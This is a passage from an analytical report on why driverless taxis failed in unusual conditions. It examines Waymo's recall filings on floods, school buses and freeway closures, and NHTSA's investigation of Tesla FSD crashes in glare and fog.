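A stopped car also blocks traffic, and other drivers may hit it. Cruise had already faced criticism for cars that stopped in San Francisco's streets and obstructed emergency services. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led the company to make its cars clear the road so quickly. He thinks a brief wait for a remote operator is justified despite the disruption.

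## Which unusual conditions have caught out driverless taxis since 2023?

Since late 2023, cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have had trouble with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, chains and gates, a power cut, a flood and a police officer. None of these is exotic. In some cases the software mishandled an arrangement of familiar things, and in others it detected the hazard but gave it too little weight.

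Most of the evidence comes from Waymo's recall filings. The filings on the pickup, the pole and the chains list the cause only as "not reported", and the flood filing leaves it blank. It is therefore easier to tell what kind of condition caught the cars out than whether training examples were missing.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

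A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup's rearmost wheels pointed to one side, so it never lined up behind the tow truck. Waymo (2024) attributed its software's incorrect prediction of the pickup's movement to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The company did not disclose the prediction, which may have been that the pickup would swing back into line.

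Tow trucks and pickups are familiar objects, and only their arrangement was new. The crash resembles the Cruise bus collision of March 2023, in which the software also misjudged how two linked bodies would move. More examples of unusual tows might have helped if Waymo had trained the prediction stage on data. But a car that kept its distance from anything in its lane would probably have avoided the pickup without working out how it was hitched.

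The two collisions are not independent evidence, because both vehicles ran the same software and hit the same towed pickup. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. It called such encounters "exceptionally rare" but gave no figure. An engineer might not have thought of this tow, but could have listed the broader case of a vehicle that doesn't travel in the direction it is pointing, which also covers a car skidding on ice.

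### A utility pole in an alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could occur only if four things were true at once:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
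2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for every plastic bag. In this case, the car detected the pole but gave it the wrong score.

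Missing data could have contributed to the low score. Waymo probably had enough pictures of poles from ordinary driving, but ordinary driving almost never shows what happens when a car hits one. If Waymo had trained the scoring on examples, engineers would have had to estimate the damage from judgement, simulation or other crashes.

Koopman suspects in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The problem arose when it pulled over into an area that the map showed as safe. He asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The fourth condition may partly explain this, because if a rubbish bin had stood beside the pole, the car might have avoided both, and testers would have seen nothing wrong.

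Waymo changed the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June. The map update was meant to bring the map up to "Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard road edge. This wording suggests that the company already had a rule for mapping poles and that its map of the alley did not follow it.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven of these collisions. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo recalled the older software in May 2025, after it had updated all 1,212 vehicles.

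The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers "or how the Waymo [automated driving system] responded to the detection", so some of the errors may have been in perception and others in planning. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin and has mostly empty space above and below it. A sensor limit could explain some of the collisions with chains, but is less likely to explain collisions with a solid gate.

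Of Waymo's recalls, this is the strongest candidate for a failure caused by missing training examples. Additional recordings of chains and gates might well have improved detection, and Waymo could have collected them on private land without waiting for a crash. But according to the filing, Waymo had already identified these barriers as "an area for improvement" through its own safety processes, and was working on software updates when NHTSA began its investigation. Waymo reported that the version released in November 2024 made such collisions significantly less likely, but did not describe what it had changed.

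### Dark traffic lights across a city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they could also ask a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

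A small increase in demand can cause long delays in such a system. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive. The backlog grows by 5 a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 10 minutes to reach the front. Every car may have interpreted its junction correctly and still be stuck waiting for an answer. Waymo did not publish how many requests it received, how long the delays were or how many cars stopped.

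According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo's cars had encountered dark signals before, though never so many at once, and they responded to each one much as the company had intended. More training examples might have made the cars confident enough to request human confirmation less often, but the direct cause of the failure was the confirmation requirement itself, which Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. The company wrote that this requirement had worked in smaller outages. An engineer planning for San Francisco could have anticipated a larger one, because an earthquake could cut power to much of the city.

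The power cut also shows a weakness in the rule that a car should stay stopped after a collision until a remote operator has checked the scene. The rule works only if operators are free to check. Collisions are normally scattered over time, so a company can staff for them, but an earthquake could cause many at once.

Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the cars information about regional power outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo did not call the change a recall.

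In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), which gives no cause. A shared fault, for example in the software or the network, seems more likely than a hundred separate road hazards at the same time. Without an official account, however, the incident is not evidence for or against missing training data.

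### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

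The car detected the danger but responded inadequately, slowing down instead of stopping. If its training data had contained no floods, it would probably have driven in at full speed. Slowing down is right for a shallow puddle, but when the water is deep it helps only if the car uses the extra time to check again and then stops.

A driverless car that cannot measure the depth of water on the road may drive into water that is too deep or stop for water that is shallow. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm from driving into deep water and *C* the harm from stopping needlessly. Stopping is the better choice if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If driving into deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the car should stop even when deep water is unlikely, as long as its probability exceeds about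 2 per cent.

The defect concerned only "higher speed roadways", so the software may have handled floods better on slower streets. This may be because *C* is larger on a fast road, where the driver behind may hit a stationary car. But in San Antonio, the software had already flagged the water as potentially impassable. More pictures of floods might have improved its estimate of *p*, but they would not have corrected a rule that let the car continue when *p* was too high.

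On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when flood risk was high. This first remedy narrowed the operational design domain, which sets where and when the cars can drive, but did not improve their response to water. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) described the final remedy as still under development.

Such a restriction works only if the company knows in time that a flood is coming. On 20 May, a weather station in Atlanta recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours, and more than one Waymo car got stuck. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that one empty car was trapped before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

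The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a journalist's ride in another Waymo car during the storm. The car pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove onto a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge after taking the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through.

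The San Antonio filing doesn't fully explain this ride. A car that enters water at normal speed has either failed to detect it or classified it as harmless, and missing training examples could contribute to either error. The sensors may also have been unable to measure the depth. The newspaper's account comes from a passenger and contains no vehicle data, so it isn't enough to determine the cause.

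Waymo had evidently anticipated floods, since its software could already flag impassable water, but flooding still caused trouble in November 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached a junction where police were directing traffic. It stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

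This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the recall filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. It fits a shorter Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times as *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That report says the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that Waymo found its software did not adequately retain the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. Waymo linked no other collision to the fault.

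An officer's gesture may last only a second but applies until the officer gives another, so the software has to remember it, whereas a car can keep checking a red light for as long as it applies. This car apparently did not remember the command reliably. Uber's and Cruise's cars had similar problems with pedestrians they had already detected. Waymo had also recalled software in 2025 because cars that had stopped for school buses could set off again too early, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

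Recordings of whole sequences, in which a truck passes in front of an officer and the traffic keeps waiting, might have helped if Waymo had trained the system to use them. More pictures of police officers would not have helped, because the car had classified the signal correctly. Alternatively, a programmer could have written a rule to obey the officer's last command until the officer changes it. The rule would need an exception for an officer who has left, perhaps a call to a remote operator after a set time.

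The officer and the passing traffic were both familiar sights. Their combination is hardly unusual either, since trucks and buses often hide an officer in the middle of a busy junction. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, the same day as one for closed freeway lanes. It covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had started sending out the corrected software in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

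### A child behind a parked car

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

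This condition had been foreseen, as a child running out from behind a parked car is a standard scenario in tests of automatic braking. Waymo says its software recognised the child and responded correctly. The collision still happened because the SUV had hidden the child until very late.

Assuming full braking from the start, at a constant 7 m/s², the Waymo car would have needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and about 4.1 metres to stop, so it was about half a metre short. Had it approached at 15 mph and started braking at the same point, it would have stopped in about 3.2 metres and not touched the child. This suggests that the important decision came before the child appeared, when the software set the car's speed for passing a double-parked SUV near a school.

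Waymo claimed that its car hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Even if the claim is correct, the collision shows that a car may still hit someone after its developer has listed a condition and tested for it, and the car has detected it in time to brake, so an injury alone does not show that the data were incomplete.

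### What could an engineer have listed?

A condition can seem obvious after a crash, so a fairer test is whether there is any sign that Waymo had considered it beforehand.

| Case | What caught the software out | Sign that Waymo already had the condition in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | New arrangement of familiar vehicles | None published |
| Utility pole | Object detected but wrongly weighed | Apparently, a specification for mapping poles |
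| Chains and gates | Familiar objects, poorly detected or wrongly weighed | Updates in progress before NHTSA's investigation |
| Power cut | Familiar signals, dark in unusual numbers | A rule for dark signals |
| Flood in San Antonio | Hazard detected but wrongly weighed | Software that could flag impassable water |
| Hidden officer | Familiar objects in an awkward sequence | The car obeyed the officer's first signal |

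A careful engineer could have listed all six conditions in general terms, and there is some sign that Waymo had listed five of them. The towed pickup is the exception and the most likely of the six to have been unforeseen, although "a towed vehicle" would be an obvious entry on any such list.

In four of the six cases, only the combination of conditions looks unforeseen: the pickup at its odd angle, the pole with no mapped edge and nothing beside it, the thousands of traffic signals dark at once, and the officer who disappeared behind traffic. In the other two, the chains and the flood, not even the combination looks unforeseen.

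Combinations are a problem because there are so many. A list of 100 ordinary road features contains 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four, and the pole collision required four conditions. Larger fleets also meet rare combinations more often. Waymo's recalls covered 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 4,488 in November 2026. If each car drives as far as before, a combination that the 2024 fleet would have met once in ten years would now occur about once a year.

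This supports the claim that engineers can list the individual elements of road conditions reasonably well but cannot test every combination. That is weaker than the premise that nobody can list the conditions on real roads. Engineers can also write some rules that hold across many combinations. If Waymo had programmed its cars not to pull over into anything taller than their bumpers, the car in Phoenix would have missed the pole regardless of the pole's damage score or what stood beside it.

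## Do failures stop once the missing condition is known?

If a driving system fails because its training data or tests lack some condition, the failures should stop once the developer adds that condition. The 2019 repeat of the Tesla trailer crash can't test this prediction, because Tesla hadn't designed the later car to brake for crossing traffic either. Waymo's record is more useful because one can compare it before and after a software change. Its cars illegally passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes, and in both cases the company identified the problem, changed its software and kept its cars on the road.

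Neither problem ended with the first fix. School-bus violations became rarer over several months, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Cars were still entering closed freeway lanes in November 2026, when California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a folding stop sign). In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, calling this an "edge case".

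The incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its buses' camera recordings. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the recordings showed repeated violations. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. In one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

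Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Its software had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this fault until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would set off again to clear the path. Engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that prioritised staying stopped over clearing the path.

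This was a design fault, because the car had recognised the bus and stopped for it. Missing training examples could still have contributed if the August release included a retrained prediction model, but Waymo didn't disclose whether it did.

The fault also explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* (CBS News) reports 20 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta by 5 December. *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (NewsNation) reports that some cars didn't stop at all and others passed the first of a bus's two stop arms before stopping beside it. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that in the Atlanta case that started the investigation, the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car could not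 see its lights or stop sign. Failing to detect the signals is a different problem from stopping for them and then leaving.

### Did the November fix work?

The Austin district told Waymo that the update was "clearly not working", because five of the 19 violations had occurred after the company promised a solution in its letter of 5 November. However, Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five violations may have involved cars running the old version.

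Later counts are more informative. The table combines figures from the district's letter, the CBS News report, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Date of count | Violations in Austin since August 2025 | New since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 1 |
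| 14 January 2026 | 24 | 4 |
| Early March 2026 | 25 | 1 |

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The district had calculated a rate of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. The count then rose by five in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, although those weeks included the winter holiday. From mid-January to 25 March it rose by two in ten weeks, or 0.2 a week. In Austin, at least, violations became less frequent but did not stop when Waymo completed the fix.

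NHTSA's figures, by contrast, suggest that failures continued after the remedy. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Most of Austin's tickets came before the remedy, so NHTSA must also have counted incidents from other places or incidents that led to no ticket.

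NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the fix shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have made incidents much less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while NHTSA's count covers almost a year after that. If cars passed 10 buses a month for two months and then 2 a month for a year, there would be 20 incidents before the fix and 24 after it, even though the rate had fallen by four-fifths.

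Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If violations in Austin had continued at 0.2 a week over the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, the district would have expected about four. The chance of finding none would have been e^(−4), or about 2 per cent. This suggests a real improvement since March, if the district kept checking its recordings as carefully as before.

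A lack of citations is weaker evidence in places where buses have no cameras. Los Angeles schools told Education Week (2026) that they had no documented incidents, but Austin would have said the same before it reviewed its recordings. Waymo's chief safety officer claimed, in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses; NewsNation reports that the Austin district mailed more than 6,700 citations in the autumn. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which neither Waymo nor the district has published.

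### New recordings and a wrong answer

In early December, after the November update, Waymo gathered data using the Austin school district's buses. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that he provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and that Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. He said "another two or three violations" followed. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, complained to The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning".

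This is weak evidence that more examples don't help. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether or when it trained a model on the recordings and installed it in the cars. Four hours in a car park also provide little variety in traffic, weather and road layout. The decline by spring would be equally consistent with a model retrained on the new recordings, a new hand-written rule, or better instructions for remote staff.

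At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that approached a bus from the opposite direction on 12 January and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

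The agent's answer makes this a supervision failure, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A gap in the training data may be an earlier cause, because with more examples the software might have recognised the signals confidently enough not to query the agent. A rule that kept the car stopped until the bus moved would also have worked, without more examples or an agent.

Remote assistance is meant to help when the software cannot interpret something, so it reduces the need for complete training data. In the San Francisco power cut, it failed because too many cars sent requests at once. Here, a single car sent a simple question about an ordinary bus in clear daylight, and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee that a car will handle situations missing from its training data.

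### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo knew before it offered freeway rides that construction zones could be a problem. At the launch in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters that construction and police activity could be different on freeways, according to Baron. Both conditions later led to California's ban.

The first incidents Waymo reported happened the following April. The table uses the company's June recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and AutoSpies' summary of a second filing, 26E086.

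| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | The same |

After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. Seven cars drove through lines of cones in the Bay Area within a month of the last Phoenix incident. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

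Waymo then stopped freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to its filing, the Bay Area incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The remedy addressed both problems and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and use remote assistance more. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

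Later incidents show that this second round of changes was also inadequate. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates and reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November. The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the Burlingame entry occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

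Waymo halted freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a second recall for closed lanes and another recall for manual traffic control. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles and, unlike June's, includes the company's sixth-generation system. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times.

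These counts don't show whether the June remedy made entries less frequent. Waymo reported 13 incidents in the first six months of freeway service and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but it has not published the freeway miles driven in either period. It also expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The incidents are also not independent. The first 13 fell on only three dates, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 24 incidents may have happened at far fewer closures.

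Waymo described the incidents as "largely isolated", according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* objects that construction zones are "a daily feature of American freeways". Both descriptions could be accurate, because construction zones are common but the layouts that a particular version of the software mishandles may not be.

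### Naming a condition is not the same as covering it

A developer can list a condition as something a car must handle without making the car handle the different forms that condition takes on the road. Waymo had listed both stopped school buses and freeway construction before the incidents, but its cars still could not handle some forms of either.

"Closed freeway lane" can refer to many arrangements. Workers may close a ramp with a sign, a lane with a row of cones, or part of a road that the car's map shows as open. In a traffic break, the police close the road ahead for a few minutes without signs or cones. Waymo's June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If there was no construction zone on Interstate 280, the improvement would not have applied to the traffic break there.

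If such variants explain why the failures continued, they support a version of the open-world argument. Engineers may be able to list every kind of condition but not every form each one takes. After each incident they add the form that caused it, but the next incident may involve another. A data set could then contain examples of every listed condition and still be incomplete.

A construction zone counts as a new variant only if it differs from earlier ones in a way that changes the car's behaviour, for instance if the car stops at a closed ramp but drives between cones. Waymo hasn't published tests that would show which differences mattered, but the seven Bay Area incidents suggest that the measures taken after Phoenix didn't work for a closure marked differently.

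A shortage of examples, if that was the only problem, would have less serious implications, because a better data set could have been adequate even though the one used at the time was incomplete. Waymo's filing lists failure to recognise the construction zone as a possible cause, and recognition of cones and signs usually improves with more training data. Continued failures after retraining would count against this explanation. However, the filing mentions improved recognition without specifying whether Waymo retrained a model, so the October incidents are only weak evidence either way.

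Conflicting priorities are the best-supported explanation for the school-bus violations of autumn 2025, and Waymo's filing suggests that they contributed to the freeway incidents too. In both cases, the software followed a sensible aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way or avoiding another hazard on the freeway, when another should have come first. If engineers wrote the priorities by hand, more pictures of buses or cones would not have corrected them. Reversing the order would also be risky, because a car that will never enter a closed lane may hit a stopped vehicle it could have steered around.

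Such conflicts are weak evidence about training data, but they extend the open-world argument to tests. Each rule may work when engineers test it alone, with problems appearing only when two rules conflict. The August 2025 release also shows that coverage can be lost. The software already had a rule about priority vehicles, and a change to the prediction stage made that rule cause violations. Developers must therefore retest a covered condition whenever related software changes.

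Human error in remote assistance matters least to the argument. Because of it, some violations after the November fix were not failures of the fix, so the later count overstates how often the new software made the wrong decision by itself. Only the January case has a published explanation that involves such an error, and NHTSA has not yet identified the causes of the rest.

California will lift its ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", CBS News reports. A demonstration on a few known layouts would show little about coverage. A random sample of real closures, not ones chosen for the test, would show more. About 300 closures without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with a human driver ready to take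 over, and testers could collect the sample the same way. The count would have to restart after any software change that could affect the result.

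## Are darkness, glare and fog gaps in the data or limits of the sensors?

Darkness, glare and fog can be either, and the same fog can be a data gap for nearby objects and a sensor limit for distant ones. If a camera image still contains a faint outline of the car ahead, a model trained on more foggy scenes may learn to find it. If fog or glare has erased the outline, more training on camera images can't restore it, and the car needs another kind of sensor or has to slow down or not drive at all.

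Glare can erase an object from a camera image because each pixel can only record brightness up to a maximum. When a low sun pushes part of the image past that maximum, the pixels showing a parked car record the same value as those showing empty road. Software that receives identical values for both scenes cannot tell them apart, however its developers trained it. A shorter exposure might allow the camera to record the difference.

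Fog removes information gradually. If visibility is *V* metres, an object *d* metres away keeps roughly e^(−3*d*/*V*) of its contrast. At 100 metres' visibility, about 22 per cent is left at 50 metres, 5 per cent at 100 and 0.25 per cent at 200. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so a difference of 0.25 per cent is smaller than one step. More training examples might therefore help the software find a car 50 metres away but probably not one 200 metres away.

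Whether 50 metres is enough to stop depends on the car's speed. At 65 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² would hit a stationary obstacle 50 metres away at about 42 mph. At 52 mph, it would just stop in time.

Darkness is usually less of a problem than glare or fog, because a car has its own lights. NHTSA's current investigation of Tesla covers only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that headlights can deal with darkness and wipers with general rain.

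### Looking for the object in the same recording

One can check whether a camera or other sensor registered an object by having a person, or a model with different training, search for it in the recording. In poor visibility, the person or model must also find the object early enough for the car to have avoided it.

| Result | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They find the object in time | A data gap or another software fault | More examples, or a change to the software |
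| They find it only when the car is too close to stop | A sensor limit at that speed | A lower speed or another sensor |
| They never find it, but the glare or fog is obvious | A sensor limit for the object | Another sensor, a lower speed or a refusal to drive |

If a viewer can find the object in the video, the camera probably captured enough to detect it, although a viewer who knows that a crash is coming has an advantage over the software. Failing to find it is weaker evidence of a sensor limit, because people usually watch compressed video and a better model might still find the object in the camera's original measurements.

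Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has made a similar argument about glare. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Robotaxi Service Begins Next Week In Austin* (2025) quotes his claim that images look washed out because of processing after the measurement. He said Tesla's software bypasses this step by using a "direct photon count", so its cars can drive almost straight at the sun. Sam Abuelsamid, a former vehicle engineer, objected that something must process the signal eventually. Processing may discard useful detail, as Musk claims, but bypassing it would not recover anything from a pixel that has already reached its maximum.

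### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It relies on cameras alone, and Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's reasoning that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The fatal crash was in Arizona, and CleanTechnica places the others in California, Virginia and Ohio. The first stage covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to the paper that closed it, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

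On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more recent incidents. The agency estimates that the investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, rather than in how well FSD sees through fog. Tesla added this system when it moved to cameras alone. It is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect "common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

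All of these conditions were foreseen. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* calls glare, fog and dust "relatively common", and Tesla had built a detector for poor visibility. Musk nevertheless wrote on X that FSD "can operate in all conditions", one of several public statements that NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify.

### What the cameras recorded in Arizona

The fatal crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock. According to the police account reported by KQED, two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help control traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, 71-year-old Johna Story.

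Bloomberg obtained the Tesla's video from the police. Carscoops writes that direct sunlight makes the road ahead impossible to see. But the video shows a car slowing down in the right-hand lane, vehicles parked on the shoulder and a bystander waving at traffic. CleanTechnica adds that the parked vehicles had their hazard lights on and that the Tesla continued at a steady 65 mph.

Glare may have hidden the 4Runner until it was too late, which would be a sensor limit under this test. But people watching the video can make out several signs of trouble, so the cameras had recorded enough to justify slowing down. FSD may have failed to slow down because Tesla had too few training examples of drivers and bystanders reacting to a crash further ahead. A hand-written rule to slow down whenever glare hides the road would also have worked, without the car having to understand why someone was waving.

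Neither description gives the time between the first warning sign and the impact, and neither writer had access to FSD's detections. A replay through a differently trained model would be better evidence, but no one has published one.

A human backup is much less useful when the same condition blinds both the person and the cameras. The driver was supposed to catch the system's errors, but he was facing the sun too. He told police that by the time he saw the stopped cars he had nowhere to go. According to a report quoted in *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, police did not charge him because the sun was in his eyes, and glare had also contributed to the first collision.

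Glare has little effect on radar, so radar might have detected the 4Runner. The car still might not have stopped, because the software could have dismissed the stationary 4Runner as a sign or bridge, as may have happened with the trailer at Williston. Carscoops suggests lidar as another remedy, saying it can detect objects beyond fog. Lidar would probably have helped in the Arizona glare, but it performs poorly in thick fog.

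### Can a car learn that it cannot see?

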